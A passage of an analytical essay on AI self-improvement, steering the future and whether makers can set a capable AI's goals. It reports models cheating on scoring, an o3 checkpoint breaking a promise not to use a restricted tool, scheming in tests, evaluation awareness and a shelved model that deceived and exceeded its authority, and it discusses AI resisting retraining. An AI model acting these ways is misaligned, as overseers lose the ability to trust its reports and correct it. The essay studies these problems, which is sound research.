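For AI software, the existing record fits either accelerating or fading growth after full automation, depending on what counts as research effort and how fast efficiency has improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year. If research effort has doubled each year, λ/β is about 1.6 and growth would speed up. But research also uses computing power for experiments. If effort has grown fourfold a year, as the computing power in the largest training runs has, the ratio is about 0.8 and growth would fade.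 Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of sixfold efficiency gains, which would raise the ratio to 1.3 even with fourfold growth in effort.

The model also assumes that AIs do all the research. If people or slow experiments remain essential, research effort will grow more slowly than capability. If it rises only with the square root of capability, the effective value of λ is halved. In the table's third row, λ then falls from 0.7 to 0.35, which is below β, and the result is a fizzle instead of an explosion.

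Something like this may explain why earlier loops did not lead to runaway growth. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones. Intel's growth slowed even so. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. But Intel's engineers remained essential throughout, so its history is weak evidence about a loop that no longer needs them.

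### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He stresses how much growth this requires. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Defenders of the claim therefore usually assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which nobody has supplied.

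He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been rising steeply. In 1960, a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.

He also objects that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. His main example from computing is the chip research discussed above.

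In the model, these cases show that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ, as a fizzle requires. The chip figures point the other way, with a ratio of λ to β of about 5. Thorstad's worry about sustained growth is harder to answer, because β may rise as the easy improvements run out, so a ratio that holds for ten doublings might not hold for thirty.

Thorstad also doubts that better hardware produces proportionately more intelligence. Bostrom suggested that AI might become easier to improve as it became more powerful. According to *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware over the past fifty years, which suggests that improvement has been getting harder. This comparison depends on how one measures intelligence, and the available measures give very different results.

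*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to such critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the weaker claim that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities enough to matter for safety. The premise requires only this weaker claim. In the table's second row, progress never speeds up, yet software still becomes a thousand times as capable in ten years.

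### Mergers and a series of changes

In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts AI as the latest major evolutionary transition. He thinks of such transitions as mergers, whereas most of the arguments above involve one kind of mind pulling away from another. The older forms remain after a merger, as solitary insects did after ants evolved. He sees the Industrial Revolution as a merger of people with heat engines, in which coal powered machines that helped to dig more coal and support more people. In his view, AI joins people with machines that can predict.

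Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are already general and humanity as a whole is already superintelligent, so he does not expect a moment when AGI or superintelligence arrives. He expects transitions to keep coming faster, because each one produces better learners, which reach the next one sooner. But he gives no rate, so his view is compatible with almost any speed.

The survival of old forms is also less reassuring than it may sound. Mitochondria survived their merger but lost the ability to live alone. Agüera y Arcas says people in cities are dependent in much the same way. If a weapon had destroyed every electronic device in the United States in 1924, when only half of homes had electricity, the country would have coped. He thinks the same attack now would cause mass death. Old forms also survive only as broad groups. Bacteria still exist, but narrower groups such as the Neanderthals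 have died out.

Genewein and colleagues still treat human-level AGI as a milestone but doubt that its arrival would be the one great change. If progress continues to accelerate, they expect a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. This fits the biological record better than a single leap, since the rise from bacteria to humans also came in several steps. The transformations from AI could still follow each other quickly.

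### AI research by AI in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Some of their results are used directly in AI development. Genewein and colleagues mention faster methods for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of AI training, and improved chip circuits. They also report that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI systems probably also help produce training data for their successors.

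Even so, Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". Besides writing code, the research includes choosing which experiments to run, waiting for computers to run them and working out what the results mean. The feedback model's strongest predictions apply only once AI can do nearly all of this work.

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance vary. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AGI may come within a decade, perhaps sooner, and that current trends could continue until at least 2030, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They also allow that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross a threshold and take off. *If Anyone Builds It* makes clear that their broader warning about superintelligence does not depend on a fast takeoff, but they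 think one would leave much less time to prepare.

Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research AI does and how much faster progress becomes as a result. Under the model, the feedback is weak if AI takes over more and more of the work but software efficiency still only triples each year. If the yearly gain keeps climbing without a matching rise in staff or computing power, the feedback loop has probably started to speed itself up.

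## What it means to determine the course of intelligence

However quickly machines improve, people alive now can affect the result only if they can have a lasting influence on which kinds of minds come to exist. This is the argument's fourth premise. The "course of intelligence" means which kinds of minds exist over the long run, what they want and how far they spread. "Determining" it can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

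### Four kinds of influence

Vinge compared the start of runaway machine intelligence to an avalanche. A hiker who accidentally knocks a stone loose and buries a village has caused a change but not steered it. A ski patrol steers an avalanche when it sets off a charge on a chosen slope so that the snow runs into an empty valley, because it acts on purpose and has some idea of the result. Once the snow is moving, nobody can control it continuously, the way a driver controls a car. The result is permanent only if the avalanche changes the landscape, for example by damming a river so that the valley becomes a lake.

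Causing a change is the easiest of these and requires no intention. People can also fix something in place without meaning to. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, a layout that suited early typewriters and outlasted them because so many people had learned it.

The premise requires people to steer the course of intelligence with lasting effect. They don't have to control it continuously, which would be hopeless over millions of years, or decide every feature of the future.

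### Oxygen and the genetic code

Bacteria influenced the course of intelligence long before there were any brains. The early atmosphere had almost no oxygen, probably less than a millionth of today's level, according to *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* (Wang and Li, 2026). Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and give off oxygen as waste, added oxygen to the air. It first built up between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago, and rose again between 1.3 and 1.0 billion years ago. It approached its present level only about 440 to 410 million years ago, by which time land plants were also producing oxygen.

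Humans could not have lived on Earth before that last rise in oxygen. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* estimates from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. It puts the minimum for open fires at about 88%. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. The first animals needed much less, perhaps 1% of today's level or below, and researchers disagree about whether a shortage of oxygen held them back. Wang and Li think more oxygen gave animals more places to live but did not directly trigger their evolution.

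The cyanobacteria had no foresight, and even with it, the effects of producing oxygen would have been hard to predict. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* cites evidence of puffs of oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago, long before the lasting rise. The puffs were brief because chemicals on the young Earth quickly used up the oxygen. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, used a computer model of this period and found that an earlier start to oxygen production led to a longer wait before oxygen accumulated, the opposite of what most people would have guessed.

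Cyanobacteria may not have determined whether the air filled with oxygen. They may have crowded out other microbes that were also on their way to producing it. If so, the air might have filled with oxygen without them, and they only affected which organism produced it.

The genetic code is the table by which cells translate genes into proteins. Cells read genes in three-letter words called codons. Each of the 64 codons stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or for "stop". Nearly all life uses the same table. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that it was a frozen accident. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (Koonin, 2017) explains the reasoning. If a codon changed its meaning, every protein whose gene contained that codon would change at once, which would usually be disastrous, so life was stuck with whatever code it started with.

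The genetic code is good, but far from the best possible. Only about one random code in ten million to a hundred million limits the damage from errors as well as the real one does. But there are more than 10⁸⁴ possible codes, so at least 10⁷⁶ of them should do as well or better. The code has stayed mostly stable for over three billion years (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017, *What Froze the Genetic Code?*). Koonin notes that each natural variant changes only one or two codons, typically for rare amino acids.

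It is unclear how much the genetic code affected intelligence. Every brain is made of cells that depend on this code, but a different code could perhaps have specified much the same proteins. The code may therefore have constrained all later life without having much effect on what evolved.

The genetic code is not permanent either. Genetic engineers have altered it substantially in living bacteria, which *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* describes as an attempt to "change the unchangeable". Koonin thinks the survival of these bacteria suggests that different codes may work about equally well, and that the obstacle is getting from one to another. When a code evolves, every intermediate form has to survive, while an engineer can plan many changes together. The code had held for three billion years, but people who understood it were able to change it within fifty years of Crick's paper.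 Anything that people try to make permanent now might likewise last only until someone more intelligent wants to undo it.

### What steering requires

Steering the course of intelligence has four conditions, and evidence could count against each of them:

1. There has to be a real choice between outcomes. This fails if the same kinds of minds would come about whatever anyone did. It would be a bad sign if developers with very different aims kept ending up with systems that wanted the same things.
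2. Someone needs some foresight. A detailed forecast isn't necessary, only good reason to think that one option makes a better outcome more likely. If predictions about how such choices turn out proved no better than guesses, the condition would fail.
3. The people with foresight need a means of acting on it. They lack one if nobody knows how to build the kind of mind they prefer, or if competition forces every developer to make the same decision.
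4. The effect has to last. It doesn't if machines that began with different goals become indistinguishable after a few generations of redesign.

Cyanobacteria clearly lacked foresight, and perhaps choice. The people who drafted the US Constitution, another of Beckstead's examples, come much closer to meeting all four conditions. They knew the document would shape later politics, they could have written a different one, and it has been hard to amend ever since. But its effects have lasted only a little over two centuries, which is very short by the standards of this argument.

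Thomas Edison changed the future less than his fame suggests, because someone else would soon have invented the light bulb if he had not. *past and future trajectory changes* therefore requires a trajectory change to be "not inevitable" as well as extremely long-lasting. The change must also matter morally, and the genetic code might not meet this requirement, since a different code might have been a permanent difference that nobody had any reason to care about.

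### Changing the date or the destination

Beckstead calls a lasting change of this kind a trajectory change. The world's trajectory is a rough summary of how the future unfolds, like a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Curing a child's blindness has an immediate benefit and may also speed up the country's development very slightly. Neither effect necessarily changes where the graphs eventually lead, but a different set of values or political system might.

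Beckstead aimed to correct a common argument about extinction. If the future could be enormous, preventing extinction matters enormously, but a small, permanent improvement might too. The size of the future alone doesn't show which is the better use of effort.

Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* turns this idea into a model that allows such comparisons, replacing the set of graphs with a single curve. The curve's height at any moment is the value humanity is producing per year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. What counts as value depends on one's ethics; for a classical utilitarian, it would be happiness minus suffering. The model requires only that value is roughly measurable and that the value of different periods can be added up. Ord gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one.

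He then considers simple ways of changing the curve. An advancement shifts it earlier by a fixed time. A speed-up compresses it, so that everything happens at, say, 1.01 times the old pace. A gain raises it by a fixed amount, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage. The curve could also last longer.

Suppose the world produces one unit of value a year for the next 100 years and ten units a year after that, until the future ends in year 10,000. The total is 100 + 99,000 = 99,100 units. The table shows how much each change would add.

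| Change | If the end date stays the same | If progress also brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens a year earlier | +9 | −1 |
| Everything happens 1% faster | +9 | −981 |
| Every year is better by 0.1 units | +1,000 | Does not apply |
| Every year is 1% better | +991 | Does not apply |
| The future lasts 100 years longer | +1,000 | Does not apply |

Moving everything a year earlier replaces one year at the present level with one year at the later, higher level, which gains 10 − 1 = 9 units. In general, Ord's formula for an advancement is the final yearly value minus the present yearly value, times the number of years gained, and it does not include the length of the future. If the future lasted 100,000 years instead, arriving a year early would still gain 9 units, but making every year 1% better would gain almost 10,000 units.

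The value of faster progress depends heavily on what ends humanity's future. If the Sun or an asteroid ends it, faster progress doesn't affect when that happens. But if the danger comes from an invention, faster progress may bring the end forward too. A one-time advance of a year then means that humanity passes through the same stages but spends a year less in the present one. A permanent speed-up is much worse, because it shortens every stage. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord therefore suggests concentrating on some kinds of progress more than others, "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

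Reducing the risk of an early catastrophe also changes where the curve leads. If the future in the example had a 20% chance of ending almost immediately, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would add 991 units on average. By comparison, Ord thinks advancing all progress by one year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive.

He also points out that many events that seem to change where history ends up only change how soon it gets there. Farming sped up history enormously, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Similarly, a company that builds a superintelligence a year before a rival would have built an equivalent one has mostly just made superintelligence arrive earlier. If its system has different goals from the rival's, and keeps them, the company may have changed where history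 ends up. Preventing a catastrophe more easily counts as such a change, because nobody can later reverse an extinction.

Ord's curve measures the value of humanity, which leaves open whether to count successors that aren't human. If machines replaced people and flourished, the curve would climb if the machines' lives counted and end otherwise.

### Would it all turn out the same anyway?

Steering would be pointless if every route led to the same place. Biologists have long argued about whether evolution works this way. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it. However many times one did so, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Much of his case rested on the Burgess Shale, a deposit of early animal fossils that the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris had studied in detail.

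Rolston (2005) reports in *Inevitable Humans* that Conway Morris came to believe the "exact reverse". Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water, which gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean (*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*). He argued that life offers a limited number of niches and that each poses problems with a limited number of engineering solutions, so separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones. Image-forming eyes, for instance, have evolved perhaps 40 times.

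Biologists have since run small versions of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could run. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results. In one experiment, 12 populations of E. coli evolved separately for more than 65,000 generations. Only one gained the ability to grow on citrate, a chemical found in citrus fruit, when oxygen was present. Researchers then replayed that population's history and found that the new ability depended on particular earlier mutations.

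Most outcomes in such experiments are more repeatable than that. Populations in the same conditions tend to improve by similar amounts, though they differ more in the traits and mutations responsible. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, show the same pattern on a larger scale. Both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Closely related lineages often evolve in the same way, but this happens less often the longer they have been apart.

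So Gould and Conway Morris may each be right at a different level of detail. Perhaps some animal was likely to build a technological civilisation eventually, but Homo sapiens was very unlikely to be the one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* takes roughly this position. It also suggests that humans look unique because the first species to fill the niche may have kept others out. If so, it matters a great deal which species gets there first, even if some species was bound to.

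The genetic code is a good example of a partly inevitable outcome. Koonin describes simulations of early life that began with many different codes. The codes stayed diverse when microbes didn't swap genes, but only a few survived when they did, presumably because a microbe with an unusual code would misread its neighbours' genes. Later versions of the model ended with a single code whose structure resembled the real one. It may therefore have been predictable that life would settle on one code of roughly this type, even if it was partly luck exactly which codons came to encode which amino acids.

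AI could develop similarly. Competition might make it almost certain that somebody will build very capable machines, and that these machines will share whatever features they need to be capable. What they use their abilities for might still be open. Steering is possible as long as something important remains open. The examples of eyes and citrate don't show whether intelligent minds also converge on the same values.

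Human decisions may converge on one result less than evolution does because, as Blount and colleagues note, natural selection has no clear counterpart in human history. But rivalry between companies and states is at least a partial counterpart, and it could be a strong one.

Steering would also be simpler if civilisations converged to some degree. In a reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. If that is right, people need only avoid extinction and other permanent failures, and can leave the details of the destination to later generations.

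### Predicting a greater mind

People cannot foresee everything a superintelligence would do, because if they could, they would already be as capable as it is. This might seem to mean that nobody can choose sensibly between one superintelligence and another.

This doesn't follow, because you can often predict that an expert will succeed without predicting the expert's moves. A beginner playing Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves. If she could, she would be able to play as well as he does. But she can be almost certain that he will win. Similarly, airline passengers don't know how the pilot will handle a crosswind, but they can be fairly sure which city they will land in.

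Such predictions depend on knowing what the expert wants. If Kasparov had decided to let the beginner win, his skill would make her victory more certain, and her forecast would be wrong. Such predictions also cover only what the expert is trying to achieve. The beginner can't tell which of her pieces will survive the game, and Kasparov's skill gives her no reason to expect that a knight she is fond of will be among them. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals could expect it to achieve them, but they would know much less about what would happen to anything the goals left out, which might include people.

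To steer the course of intelligence, people therefore mostly need to foresee what goals machines will have, while they can still affect those goals. Their foresight can be quite rough. In the example above, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point was worth over a hundred times as much as having everything happen a year earlier, so even a small improvement in the odds would be worth a lot. But someone who misunderstands what goals a machine will end up with could easily lower the odds instead.

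## Whether makers can set the goals of a more capable mind

Bacteria did not choose what humans would want, but if machines come to outthink people, people will at least have designed the process that produced the first of them. How much this helps depends on whether makers can give a machine the goals they choose. AI researchers call this the problem of alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

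Pessimists often reason like this:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a very intelligent machine could want almost anything.
2. Training selects behaviour, and many different goals produce the same behaviour, so developers can't tell from good behaviour which goals a machine has.
3. A capable enough machine resists changes to its goals.
4. An early mistake may therefore become permanent.

If the argument holds, a mistake would be hard to notice and even harder to undo, but it does not show how likely one is.

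### Whether intelligence fixes goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

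Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. One of his hypothetical machines has the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a machine seems absurd partly because people have only met human minds. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, despite their apparent differences, are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds.

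Moral realists, who hold that moral claims can be true whatever anyone thinks of them, have a reason to disagree, because a wise enough mind might discover what is right and act on it. Its makers then wouldn't have to choose its values. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty.

Even if moral truths exist, intelligence would lead a mind to act on them only if it were sufficient to find them, if understanding them produced a motive, and if that motive outweighed everything else the mind wanted. Bostrom's argument holds if any one of these conditions fails. An agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires, or it might understand perfectly but have a stronger desire. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains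 except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, including scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

*Arguing Orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis. It starts from the claim that AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build, could have essentially any goal, and argues that physically possible superintelligences could too. It then argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build, directly or through other machines.

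Bostrom is probably right that a very intelligent machine could lack good values. Clever people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so it would be rash to rely on intelligence alone to produce good values. A machine that found the moral truth might also conclude that humans matter less than they hope.

Goals might still shift as a mind becomes more capable. Someone addicted to a drug, for example, might lose the craving if an operation made them far more intelligent. But the shift might not be an improvement, and it would be bad if the makers had got the goals right.

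The orthogonality thesis is not pessimistic in itself. If almost any goal can be combined with great intelligence, good goals can be too, so makers have the choice of goals that steering requires. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence the chosen goals.

### Right behaviour for the wrong reason

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, usually another program, scores what the system does but has no direct access to why the system does it.

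*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases in which systems learned something other than what their makers intended. One system was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Another system was supposed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

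An obvious remedy is to move the coin around. A system that always runs right then scores badly, and further training corrects it. This works whenever the wrong goal sometimes leads to behaviour that scores badly, but it doesn't work on a system whose goal is to please the grader, because that system does whatever scores well, wherever the coin is.

One objection to the pessimists is that the goals that fit the same behaviour are not equally likely. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine that counted sand than one with human-like values. This is less clear now that developers start from models trained on vast amounts of human writing. Such a model has already learned something about honesty and promises, so its makers don't have to define them in code, and further training may only need to make the model act on what it has learned. But fraudsters also understand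 honesty, so understanding it doesn't guarantee honest behaviour.

### Evolution and contraception

The pessimists' favourite precedent is human evolution. In a loose sense, natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes. This gave them desires, such as those for sex, sweet food and the company of children, which usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Very few people want to spread their genes as widely as possible. Once humans knew enough about reproduction, they invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

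The timing is the most worrying part of the comparison for anyone who plans to test an AI before trusting it. For nearly all of human history, people behaved much as natural selection favoured. The difference between what they wanted and what selection had "trained" them for became obvious only after they were capable enough to change their circumstances. An AI might likewise behave well until it had options that its training never covered.

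But engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. Evolution selected only for how many descendants survived. It could not inspect a brain to find out what its owner wanted, foresee contraception, or arrange experiences that would correct a desire before it caused trouble. Engineers choose the training data, and they can study the activity inside a network, test it in invented situations, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike what they find. Evolution also had no intentions, so contraception did not defeat anybody's plan.

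Dog breeding is a closer comparison in some ways, because breeders had a purpose. They turned wolves into animals that are mostly fond of people, without knowing about genes. However, they could easily judge how a dog behaved, and dogs remained less intelligent than their breeders. Breeding shows that deliberate selection can shape what an animal wants, but not that it would work on a mind whose plans the breeder couldn't follow.

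So the history of evolution gives little reason to think that AI must go wrong in the same way, but it is a good reason not to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour in familiar conditions. The engineers' advantages help only if their tools are good enough to detect when the machine's actual goals differ from those its behaviour suggests.

### Why a machine might protect its goals

Bostrom thinks nearly any agent with a goal for the future has a reason to resist changing it, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent still has it later. Most parents, for example, would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it also made them happier. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent changes its plans when it learns something new. He thinks it may matter more to software than survival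 does. A program with many copies can lose one without much harm to its goal, but changing the goal in all of them would do that goal severe harm.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if that part is unlikely ever to be worth the memory it takes up. People are often happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

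These exceptions suggest that makers could try to give a machine a final goal of letting people correct its other goals. People could then still fix mistakes in those goals. But this goal would also have to come from training, and makers would have the same doubt about whether the machine really had it or only behaved as if it did.

A machine with a reason to resist retraining may also lack the ability. Developers routinely retrain their models, whatever goals the models have, so early errors in those goals are not permanent today. They could become permanent if a machine could stop the retraining, or if it hid the errors until people had stopped looking for them.

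By the same reasoning, a machine with good goals would also try to protect them. If makers succeeded once in giving a machine such goals, they might have its help in preserving them.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People who train a superintelligence will have to judge work that they can't fully follow. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes an early attempt to study this problem before any such machine existed. A small model took the place of the humans, and a large one took the place of the superintelligence. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

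1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers new questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a large model on its answers.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

The result is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

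If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the copy with the perfect teacher 80, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 60 and recover none of it.

OpenAI used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 to train the far more capable GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. When OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to be more confident in its own predictions, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, a model between the two. It also solved hard problems that its supervisor had got wrong. GPT-4 probably knew how to do most of these tasks already, so the flawed answers only had to show it which task to do.

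Later work found several limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. The paper's method, which learns which of several supervisors to trust, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are closer in size. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), too many examples from the teacher can eventually eliminate the student's advantage, even when the student is much more capable.

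AI systems have started to do this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But the copies also cheated on the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The gains also "vanished in production", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results*.

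These experiments are encouraging about ability but provide less evidence about goals. Researchers can calculate the gap only for tasks with known correct answers, and there is no such answer for what goals a machine should have. The small supervisor in these experiments also makes unintentional mistakes about a student that is not concealing anything, whereas human supervisors might face a student that has learned which mistakes they tend to make.

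### Testing whether a model aims to please its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, published a way to test for this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, the researchers changed the models' beliefs so that the grader seemed to reward something other than what the developers wanted.

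To make a model believe a false claim about what its grader wanted, the researchers trained it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated the claim as common knowledge. A model that was simply told the claim might not believe it, or might guess that it was in a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that they needed it to finish the job.

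The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The purpose of the run was to increase capability, and it included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
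| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sometimes broke its promise even when it identified the conflict in its written reasoning. Its honesty depended mostly on what it predicted would score well.

Two copies are necessary because a single model that learned its grader liked a certain style of code, and began to use it, might have inferred that users liked the style too. The preferences are reversed in the second copy, so only a model that sides with the grader changes its behaviour to match the grader both times. In tests with harmless coding styles, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. The models' preferences changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation.

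The researchers also checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes training three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. In a model that others had trained to cheat for reward, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

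This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the wrong goal as a side effect, at least before safety training, but it does not show how much of the tendency remains in the models people use. The trend also varied between tasks, and the comparison of broken promises covers only two versions of one model. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training might not remove the tendency. When developers punish a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalizes lies. The researchers did, however, notice a possible wrong goal, change the model's beliefs to expose it, and measure how it developed during training, which evolution could not do.

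### What alignment training has achieved

Other recent results show that training can make models behave better. In controlled tests of several leading models, OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an early training method that reduces this behaviour. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude, working on its own, trained other models to behave better on tests for deception, flattery and similar failings. Its best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it worked better than the ideas of experienced human researchers.

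The trend in released models has also been partly good. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also finds the newer model less likely to violate safety and security restrictions.

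Some of this improvement may come from GPT-6 Astra behaving well in order to pass evaluations, as a reward-seeking model would. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that the model is remarkably good at noticing when someone is evaluating it. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

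On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, but a model that never gives up may also ignore limits.

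The decision shows that developers can sometimes detect a problem and act before release, which evolution never could. It also shows that alignment doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who advocates a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but was not reassured. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers have "only unreliable heuristics, not principled solutions". Halving the rate of serious warnings is an achievement for a heuristic, but no one can yet show that the remaining failures are harmless.

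### From today's models to a much larger leap

All this evidence comes from models whose behaviour people can still mostly judge. Højmark and colleagues could tell when o3 broke its promise because they had designed the situation. They could not have done the same for a plan that nobody understood. Nor can any program check whether a plan is good for people, the way a computer could check the Riemann proof. A far more capable machine would probably be better at recognising tests. It would also face situations unlike any in its training, where Jeon and colleagues found that weak supervision often fails.

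Some of the evidence may still carry over. A more capable model should be less likely to misunderstand what its makers mean, so one source of error may shrink. Makers could also raise intelligence above the human level in many steps, as happened between bacteria and humans, with each generation of machines helping to train a slightly more capable one. The finding that supervision works better across smaller gaps supports this approach.

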